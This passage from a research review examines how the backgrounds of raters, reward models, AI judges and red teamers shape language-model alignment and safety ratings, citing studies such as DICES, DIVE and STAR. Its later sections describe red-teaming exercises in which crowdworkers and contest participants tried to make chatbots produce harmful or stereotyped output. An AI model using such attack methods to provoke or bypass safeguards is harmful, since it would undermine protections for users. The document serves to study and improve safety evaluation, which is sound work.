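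The researchers also examined the models' training data. Across six datasets, there were between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, though the great majority had no clear leaning. Over eight policy areas, the balance of opinion in the data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' answers. OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its data from every stage, already leaned the same way before it was trained on any rater's preferences. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, correlations over eight policy areas cannot prove that the data caused the leaning, but they make it hard to attribute all of it to raters.

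Preference training can also leave existing leanings in place. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training and found its partisan structure intact. Reward models also inherit leanings from their base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two reward models that one developer had built from the same preference data, the one based on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

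Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from different base models on identical data. The difference between Gemma and Llama narrowed as they added comparisons, but they needed roughly 100,000 to overcome it. Even then, a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both. These were small models and the test concerned single words, so the result may not carry over to opinions on immigration or abortion. But it does mean that two companies could hire the same raters, collect the same choices and end up with reward models that score values differently.

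The answers raters write may influence a model's opinions more than the answers they choose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each free-form answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the models' answers came early, while they were learning to imitate example answers. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral after training on real conversations with ChatGPT's GPT-3.5. The same model became 15 points more supportive after training on a set of machine-written examples.

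Preference training usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take the same side. A rater choosing between two answers that both support immigration may be judging clarity or tone, and the choice doesn't indicate which side to take on immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, preference training did change the models' positions. Ordinary data also changed them in some cases. For example, two of the three training methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points.

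InstructGPT's contractors both wrote example answers and ranked outputs. If OpenAI's training worked in the same way, they influenced the model's opinions mainly through the answers they wrote. They also followed OpenAI's instructions, which could have favoured certain positions regardless of who the contractors were. None of these experiments varied the instructions while keeping the raters the same, or the reverse. Until someone does both with one base model, it remains a plausible guess that OpenAI's raters made its models more liberal, though there is strong evidence that other things contributed.

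### Reward models and the people they agree with

If raters' opinions drove the liberal shift, reward models should show it most clearly, because they learn directly from raters' choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the OpinionQA measure to seven open reward models by converting their scores for each possible answer into probabilities. The models' answers were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education, nearly the reverse of the 2023 result. They were also relatively close to the answers of people with incomes under $30,000, and far from those of people at the political extremes.

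Training on human preferences does not always produce a model that resembles educated liberals. But low-income and moderate respondents are also the ones who give evenly spread answers to Pew's questions. Elle's ranking may have the same flaw as the earlier ones, so it is not proof that Southerners' tastes shaped these models.

A more direct test is to compare a reward model's choices with those of real people who saw the same answers. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine reward models using PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues had examined. PRISM's roughly 1,500 participants reported nine characteristics, including age, religion and where they lived. For each group, the researchers calculated how often a reward model preferred the same answer in a pair as the participants did. They then took the difference between the groups with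 the highest and lowest rates of agreement.

Across the nine models, that difference ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points by religion, 3.5 to 8.4 by ethnicity, 2.7 to 8.1 by location and 0.8 to 5.6 by gender. However, a category with many small groups will produce a large gap between its extremes by chance. One model's gap of 10.1 points between religions was compatible with chance, while another's gap of 8.1 points between locations was almost certainly real. Li and colleagues consider religion, ethnicity and location the most important characteristics overall. They suspect that developers recruit raters unevenly around the world, but the training data rarely include information about who the raters were.

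A second experiment in the same study provides weaker evidence. The researchers asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then had reward models score the answers. "Non-religious" answers scored −6.3 on average, "Muslim" answers −7.1 and "Buddhist" answers −7.2. No Muslim or Buddhist wrote any of these answers, so the scores may reflect how well the models imitate each group.

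Li and colleagues also retrained reward models to give more similar scores to answers written for different groups, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In a reward model based on Llama, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points. Its accuracy also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8 percent on a standard test of ordinary chat and from 92.7 to 87.5 percent on safety. Some loss is expected, since a reward model that gave every answer the same score would treat all groups equally but be useless. A developer would have to decide whether a smaller gap is worth having if it comes from serving some groups less well.

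### AI judges in place of human raters

Developers also ask language models to rate text directly, as Korom and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, using the physicians' form. These AI judges are cheap and fast, and developers may assume that they answer like an average person.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. The researchers used the OpinionQA measure to compare these ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. The models came closest to White and college-educated raters when they were not told whom to imitate. Tuned models scored on average 0.047 higher with White raters than with Black raters, and base models scored 0.089 higher. Scores with men and women were almost equal.

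This study handles the problem of evenly spread answers better than most. It repeated the comparison by counting only how often a model's top choice matched a group's most common rating, and the order of the groups stayed the same. However, each text had only about six ratings, so a group's "distribution" for a single text can come from very few people. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may behave differently.

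*The Ghost Annotator*, by Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), had four small Llama and Qwen models label posts for violence, hate speech and similar qualities. The researchers picked out the labels that no human rater had chosen and built a profile of each model based on how unusual those labels were. They then compared it with similar profiles of human raters from ten groups.

The models came closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. About 29 percent of these women were among the quarter of raters nearest to the model, compared with about 22 percent of these men. The gap is moderate, since both figures would be around 25 percent if group made no difference. These men were the largest group in the pool, so low participation does not explain their distance from the models.

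Lai and colleagues think the cause is the web text that all four models learned from, since the figures barely changed from one model to another. The figures were this similar when the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets and compared them with the same human raters, but the pattern did not hold when they used those raters' own dataset. One Llama model was then closest to Indian men aged 30 to 50, and one Qwen model was closest to young Arab men. The similar figures may therefore owe more to how these particular people rate than to anything the models have in common, much as the evenness of people's survey answers determined whom the base models seemed to represent.

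### Telling a model to answer as a member of a group

Telling an AI judge whose view to take seems to do little to correct any default lean towards some people. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions, describing the group in a short biography, in the answer to an earlier survey question or in an instruction to pretend. Most models came somewhat closer to the group named, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst stayed behind. Even this modest gain is a generous estimate, because the researchers counted whichever description worked best on each question. Elle used the same three methods on reward models and found tiny effects, with most models matching a group better when the prompt did not mention it.

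Occhipinti and colleagues show that an average effect near zero can hide harm to some groups. Naming a group improved base models' agreement with raters from every group. In tuned models, which developers normally use, it slightly improved agreement with White raters and men but reduced agreement with women and with Asian and Black raters. Agreement with Black raters fell by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Agreement with Black women on offensiveness fell by 0.087.

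The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did. Tuned models told to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters gave lower scores than average, while models told to answer as an Asian person gave higher ones.

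A prompt can also appear to work for the wrong reason. The models initially rated politeness too low, and naming almost any group raised their ratings, bringing them closer to those of people in general. Only 5 of 11 group descriptions moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed. A developer who tested the method only on politeness might conclude that it captured each group's perspective, then use it to decide which comments Black users find offensive, where it did the most damage. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using such prompts in place of recruiting people from the group. To check whether the imitation is accurate, a developer would at least need ratings from real members of the group on the same task.

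## How ratings of chatbot safety vary with who is rating

Google researchers and colleagues at two British universities asked people from many groups to judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,340 conversations, each rated by at least 60 people. Developers usually ask three to five people about each item and keep a single verdict. With 60 or more raters, researchers can see who disagreed with the single verdict.

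This problem arose with software for detecting toxic comments before it arose with chatbots. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues pointed out that raters had marked posts in African American English as offensive. A detector trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect as offensive. In 2022 Sap's group studied raters' beliefs as well as their backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 641 people in that study rated 15 posts and another 173 rated about 600. Raters' backgrounds and attitudes were related to whether they flagged anti-Black posts, but less closely to how they rated vulgar posts or posts in African American English. Aroyo and colleagues cite another study in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from people in neither group. A rater is in-group when a text is about the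 rater's own group and out-group otherwise.

### How Google built DICES

The conversations came from an earlier project in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

DICES consists of two sets of conversations, one of 990 and one of 350. For the larger set, Google recruited 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, and balanced them by country and gender. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For the smaller set, it recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and each person rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 13 raters from the larger set and 19 from the smaller one for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The 104 people left in the smaller set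 were 57 women and 47 men. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (of Latin American origin), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

Raters first said whether they could understand the conversation. They then answered "no", "yes" or "unsure" to 16 safety questions, or 24 in the larger set, about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so objecting to a celebrity endorsement counted the same as seeing incitement to violence. In the smaller set, just over 60 percent of the overall verdicts were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

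Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 percent of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30 percent of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. A diverse pool of raters is therefore not necessarily stricter than specialists, at least if the developer uses the majority's label.

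### One reply and two majorities

In one of the 350 conversations, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree". The chatbot replied "Great!" and said it would be there when the person returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure.

Homan and colleagues report that 70 percent of Black raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters. They suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. The gaps by gender and age were smaller. Sixty-one percent of women and 55 percent of men chose "unsafe", as did 67 percent of the oldest age group and 55 percent of the youngest. A developer who kept only the majority verdict would record "unsafe" and lose these differences.

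The verdict could change with a different mix of raters. If three quarters of the raters had been White and one quarter Black, and each group had answered as it did here, only 44.5 percent would have called the reply unsafe. The developer would have recorded no objection, although most Black raters objected. Recruitment affects the result even more when panels are small. A panel of five would produce a majority for "unsafe" about 25 percent of the time if drawn from people who split like the White raters, and about 84 percent of the time if drawn from people who split like the Black raters.

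One conversation is weak evidence about the groups. The percentages come from 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. If race made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance in about one in 40 conversations that divided raters as evenly, and the researchers chose this example from 350 conversations.

### Patterns across the whole dataset

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for group patterns across all 350 conversations. From the levels of agreement between raters, corrected for chance, they calculated a group association index:

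index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means that a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. To test whether chance could explain a group's index, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details while leaving their ratings in place. They then counted how often a random group of the same size had an index at least as extreme.

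Neither age nor gender mattered on its own. The clearest patterns came from combinations of ethnicity and gender:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

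After a correction for the number of groups tested, only the White men's index remained significant. This group had only nine men, who preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in the whole pool. The low figures for Asian women mean that they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. A developer who recruited a few of them to supply "the Asian woman's view" would be assuming a shared view that this pool did not have.

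The racial groups also differed in age. Prabhakaran and colleagues place 18 of the 25 White raters in the oldest age group and 13 of the 23 Black raters in the youngest, so some of the apparent effect of race could come from age. The ages are also uncertain, because Prabhakaran and colleagues place 34 of the 104 raters in the youngest group, while Aroyo and colleagues place 49 there.

Homan and colleagues tried to separate such influences with a multilevel model, which they fitted to all 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. In simplified form:

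rating = baseline + conversation effect + rater effect + group effects + error

The conversation effect accounts for some conversations being worse than others, and the rater effect accounts for some people being stricter. Without the rater effect, the model would count one strict person's 350 ratings as 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. The group effects capture what ethnicity, gender, age and education add, alone or in combination.

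Ethnicity alone again made little clear difference. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, whereas East Asian women were about 53 percent less likely to do so than White men. Combining the two groups as "Asian" would have hidden both results. Age also had a strong effect in the model, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. One passage links older groups to fewer "safe" ratings, while the discussion says younger raters chose "unsafe" more often.

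All groups of raters were more likely to rate a conversation "unsafe" when it was more severe, but the size of the increase varied. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20 percent for conversations that experts considered benign to 53 percent for those they considered extreme. The increase for White raters was 11 percentage points. There were only ten Indigenous raters, and the category combined peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Alaska Natives, so this result is better treated as a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters than as an estimate of their views.

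DICES is too small to compare groups reliably by topic. About 22 percent of its 350 conversations concerned race, 14 percent politics and 10 percent gender. Medical subjects made up 7 percent, or about 25 conversations.

### The same question for generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a successor to DICES that covers images generated from written prompts. Of its 1,000 pairs of prompts and images, 450 involve bias, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent. The pairs came from a public challenge to make image generators produce unsafe pictures.

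The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and kept the ratings of 637 who passed attention checks. The raters fell into 30 groups of about 21 people, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images, and 20 to 30 people saw each image. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, from "not at all" to "completely". This design mostly avoids the overlap between age and ethnicity in DICES.

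Overall agreement was only 0.24, but the average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57 percent chance of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A woman had a 55 percent chance of giving a higher score than a man. For the youngest and oldest groups the figure was 50.3 percent, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter. The ethnic and gender differences were smaller when raters judged how other people would react, with figures of 53 and 52 percent.

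Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. To imitate an ordinary safety test, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the average verdicts. South Asian, Latine and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 images in the bias category that panels of other raters passed, or 5 to 6 percent of the images in that category. In the same category, White panels tended to pass 17 images that non-White panels flagged. Panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more images than panels of men in each of the three categories. Age made little difference for violent or explicit images, but the youngest raters flagged more cases of bias.

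Rastogi and colleagues also compared the pool with raters trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers. All three missed many of the images of bias that the diverse raters considered harmful. The policy raters missed many partly because the researchers gave first priority to images that exactly two of five policy raters had called unsafe, so the majority had called them safe. The classifiers had no part in the selection, so their misses are better evidence of a blind spot. The comparison also used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores, which makes the pool look stricter. In DICES, by contrast, the experts flagged many more conversations than the raters' majority did.

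### What demographics add once the rater is known

If groups differ, a developer might be able to predict a person's ratings from age, gender and ethnicity. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* on five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. One version saw only the text. Others also saw the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and education, or an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

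Demographics somewhat improved the predictions for raters whose other ratings were in the training data. Each rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For raters the model had not encountered, demographics were almost useless. Most of the benefit for familiar raters was for those with a unique combination of traits, so the model was apparently using demographics to identify individuals.

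The multilevel model for DICES supports the same conclusion. Which rater gave a rating and which conversation it was for accounted for about 59 percent of the variation in ratings. With demographics and the round of data collection included, the figure was about 60 percent, although the two figures may not be based on exactly the same ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variation in several datasets.

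These results strengthen the case against using a demographic description in place of a person. They also show the limits of token recruitment, since a panel with only one Black rater would have had a 30 percent chance of getting someone who did not call the lynching reply unsafe.

They are a much weaker argument against measuring group differences, because group membership can explain little of the variation in votes even when the groups vote very differently. Race accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in the 48 Black and White raters' verdicts on the lynching reply, yet most Black raters called it unsafe and most White raters did not. If 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another, equal in size, call a reply unsafe, group membership explains just 1 percent of the variation, even though the majorities of the two groups disagree.

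Orlikowski and colleagues also note that rater characteristics seem to matter most when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts. A general dataset contains few such items for any one group. The poor predictions for new raters may also partly reflect small samples, since DICES had only 104 raters to show how age, gender, ethnicity and education combine.

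### Ratings without a settled view behind them

A more basic objection is that some ratings express no opinion at all. Survey researchers call these "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues found likely examples in PRISM, where some people had rated an identical exchange more than once. One participant said "Hello" to a chatbot, received a routine offer of help and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

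Judgments of harm can be unstable too. The researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

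When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts. Verdicts that seem to represent a population can therefore depend on how a developer cleans its data. The original verdicts were not necessarily wrong, since removing a large share of any panel will change some close votes. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter removed lenient people as well as erratic ones. Someone who gave every prompt a score of 100 would pass a consistency test, whereas the DICES researchers removed raters for giving every conversation the same label. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether training on the filtered ratings produces a better reward model.

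Inconsistent raters are also unlikely to explain the differences between groups. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or nothing about which raters were inconsistent. If the same share of each group answers at random, the gap between the groups shrinks. For example, a true gap of 40 percentage points would appear as 30 if a quarter of each group guessed. Random answers hide disagreement between groups more often than they create it, though they can do either in a small sample.

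Differences in how people understand the question are harder to rule out. DICES asked whether a reply engaged with a controversial topic, and raters in India and the United States could have had different topics in mind. A consistency check would not reveal this, because each rater would give the same answer every time. Researchers have to ask raters for their reasons. DIVE's raters could explain their scores in writing, and Wang, Díaz and colleagues examined the resulting 5,372 comments in *Just a Strange Pic*.

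### Telling a group difference from noise

Having people rate some items more than once shows how much their own answers vary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even 5 percent of the items would help, as would rewording some and changing their order. If people contradict themselves on an item about as often as two groups disagree about it, a developer has little reason to attribute the disagreement to differences between the groups.

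Researchers also need enough people in each group. When about half of a group calls a reply unsafe, the margin of error is roughly 33 percentage points with 9 raters, 20 points with 25 raters and 10 points with 100 raters. To reliably detect a 10-point gap between two groups on a single reply, a study would need almost 400 people in each group. Developers are unlikely to pay for that many ratings of every reply, so researchers combine many replies and use multilevel models or permutation tests to account for the same people rating all of them.

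Prabhakaran and colleagues got firmer results from a larger pool of raters in D3, a collection of social media comments that 4,309 people in eight world regions had rated for offensiveness. Raters in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa each agreed with one another more than with people elsewhere, and these patterns remained significant after correction. Raters aged 18 to 30 also formed a distinct group, unlike in DICES. Because the characteristics that matter can vary by task, a developer can't recruit raters by the same list every time.

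A limited but practical finding survives both objections. Most disagreement about safety is between individuals, including individuals in the same group, but on some items, particularly those about race or bias, groups differ enough that the verdict depends on who is recruited. In the DIVE simulations, this happened with a few percent of bias images for each ethnic group. That is a small share of a test set, but a product that generates millions of images would produce many such images.

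### From ratings to a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether such differences carry through to a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. At least two people rated each of 1,761 responses, and raters disagreed on about 85 percent of them. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

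The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants'.

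The experiment is better evidence that the choice of raters changed the models than that it improved them, and it does not establish that White liberals make better raters. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored the results, so "better" means scored higher by that model. Its scores matched human experts' judgments 85 percent of the time, but Ali and colleagues did not ask Black or conservative participants whether they preferred the models trained on their own ratings. The open models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested as judges came closest to White and college-educated raters. If GPT-4o mini leans the same way, its scores could have favoured the models trained on White participants' ratings.

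How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on majority votes. But there were 5,475 individual ratings, while majority voting left at most one verdict for each of the 1,761 responses, so the advantage may come partly from having more data. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of training examples.

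## Who does the red teaming, and how their targets differ from users' complaints

Raters judge the answers they receive, but red teamers also decide what to ask, so red teamers' interests and experience affect which failures a developer learns about. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its models, and they made 38,961 attempts.

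Anthropic asked the red teamers to make the model "behave badly" and let them choose their own topics. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful", and they trained a preference model on these choices. They then used it to make other versions of the assistant safer, so the red teamers' ideas of harm influenced the training as well as the testing.

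Of the 115 people who answered a survey, 82 percent were white and 92 percent reported no disability. One was Hispanic, two were 65 or older and none was under 25. According to the researchers, 66 percent held a degree, compared with 33 percent of the public. (Their table implies 64 percent.)

The survey provides little information about who wrote the attacks. About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, averaging about 620 each, while the others averaged 28. All 50 may be among the 209 people who did not answer the survey. Anthropic also collected the data anonymously, so the researchers could not test whether a red teamer's background affected the type of attack or its success.

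Pay and instructions probably affected the attacks too. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some produced attacks quickly by reusing a template. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, the most common topics included discrimination, hate speech and violence. The researchers saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, and they suggest that domain experts might have tried this.

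Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 sampled attempts from 0 to 4, as the original red teamer had done. Agreement among the four raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.32, rising to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

The conclusions about safety also depended on the measure. Larger assistants trained with RLHF were harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, but the red teamers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size. The preference model's scores are weaker evidence because Anthropic had trained those assistants to do well on them.

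### What red teams look for and what users flag

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind later compared Anthropic's attacks with failures that users had reported. In *STAR* (2024), they took random samples from four collections of dialogues: Anthropic's set, a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, their own red-teaming exercise (also called STAR), and conversations from 2023 that users of a proprietary system had flagged for undesirable behaviour. Software sorted the dialogues into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers named the groups. The table gives the number of dialogues in six of these groups.

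| Topic | User flags | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| Image analysis and software | 426 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Refusals and AI training | 347 | 128 | 682 | 35 |
| Medicine and wellness | 124 | 139 | 147 | 564 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 | 140 | 45 | 1,013 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 797 | 35 | 39 |
| All 20 topics | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

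Advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the users' flags but about half a percent of Anthropic's attacks. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 0.4 percent of the flags and 21 percent of the attacks.

The mix of topics in users' flags overlaps by 45 percent with the public DEF CON contest, 31 percent with STAR and 30 percent with Anthropic's attacks. To calculate the overlap, take the smaller of the two collections' shares for each of the 20 topics and add these up, so that identical mixes would score 100 percent. More than half of the contest's lead over each of the others comes from the topic of refusals and AI training.

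User complaints miss some harms, so they don't show that Anthropic's red teamers were looking in the wrong place. A user who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain, and the victim never sees the conversation. Users who flag problems are also a selected group, since they must notice a problem and care enough to report it. Someone who follows plausible but bad medical advice may do neither. The complaint counts also ignore severity, so a dangerous answer counts the same as a poor restaurant recommendation.

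The comparison has technical weaknesses too. The dialogues came from different models, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the grouping. Their red teamers could not upload documents, unlike users of some real products. The paper's main text and appendix attribute the flags to users, but a caption attributes them to the researchers.

Even so, the differences are large enough that a developer relying on either source alone would miss much of what the other contains. The instructions given to red teamers explain part of the gap. STAR's most common topics were gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine, all of which the researchers had assigned. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that instructions implicitly limit which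 harms an exercise can find.

Professional red teams may also know little about users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in red teaming or closely related jobs, and found that the work lacked a user-centred approach. Some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. The interviewees were aged 20 to 35, and only two were women. The researchers found them through social networks and referrals, so the sample may not be typical of the profession.

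Some newer exercises come closer to ordinary use. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes testing how chatbots respond to people in distress, including those who have lost a loved one. In late 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took part in an exercise open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide.

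In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) present that exercise as a response to the criticism that in-house teams favour developers' categories of harm over those users might describe. Several of the researchers work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped run the exercise, so they have a stake in the method. An open invitation widens the pool of red teamers, but the organiser can still decide what they look for. Here, participants attacked scenarios that NIST had written.

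### Raters from the group under attack

STAR also tested whether it matters who attacks a model and who judges the result. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 dialogues with a proprietary model, and 286 people judged them. Of the 313 participants, 198 did both. All lived in the United States and worked in English.

Software assembled each red teamer's instructions from several parts, such as the rule they should try to make the model break and the kind of use to imitate. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also assigned a target group defined by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for members of each target group to make half of the attacks on that group.

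Two raters from the target group then judged, on a four-point scale, whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their reasons. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third member of the group, acting as arbitrator, read the dialogue and both explanations before adding a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged dialogues in their own fields.

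To measure the effect of matching, Weidinger and colleagues also gave some dialogues to out-group raters. In-group raters found a violation in 45 percent of cases. The paper's text gives the out-group rate as 30 percent, but its results table gives 39 percent. The table is more credible, since a second table in the appendix gives 38 percent. Even 39 percent is puzzling, because the results table also gives an out-group rate of 41 percent for each of the two rules, and the combined rate should not be lower than both.

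The gap was clearest for hate speech, where in-group raters found violations in 50 percent of cases and out-group raters in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether one gap was larger than the other, so these results don't establish that matching matters only for hate speech. They also compared simple proportions without accounting for the same people rating many dialogues, so the evidence for the hate speech gap may be weaker than it looks.

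The written explanations suggest that in-group and out-group raters differed in what they objected to, not only in how strict they were. In-group raters objected more often to indirect references to their group and to flattering stereotypes. Out-group raters objected more often when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and they were more likely to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer. Earlier research had found group differences in ordinary safety ratings, but in this comparison every rater judged content about a particular group.

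Belonging to the group made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. In-group red teamers got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of attempts and out-group red teamers in 29 percent, a difference compatible with chance. The researchers had expected people to know the slurs and stereotypes aimed at their own group better, which might make their attacks more realistic. That could still be true, because success rates don't measure realism.

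Arbitration helped identify why raters disagreed. In one dialogue, the chatbot acknowledged that the user might have experienced racism from a white woman and added that not all white women are racist. Both raters had reservations about the wording. The arbitrator partly agreed with each, but decided that the chatbot had rejected a stereotype the user had introduced.

In other cases, raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes "promotes" them. A developer would need to clarify the rule to settle that, whichever group the raters come from. Weidinger and colleagues support arbitration mainly by describing the quality of such reasoning. They did not test whether arbitration leads to better decisions than a simple vote of three raters.

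Assigning targets also let the researchers compare how the model treated different groups. The model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than its separate results for race and gender would predict. However, the researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as planned.

Only 46 percent of DeepMind's participants said they had no disability, compared with 92 percent in Anthropic's survey. But DeepMind's questionnaire listed anxiety and depression and Anthropic's did not, so the two groups may have been more alike than they appear.

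### The cost of testing for insults to one's own group

Recruiting people from a stigmatized group as red teamers means asking them to provoke insults against themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard such people as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice.

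The participants drew on their own lives. One had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and built a test around that. Together they made 82 attempts and considered 52 successful. But the study had no comparison group of people from prestigious universities, so it cannot show that such a group would have found less.

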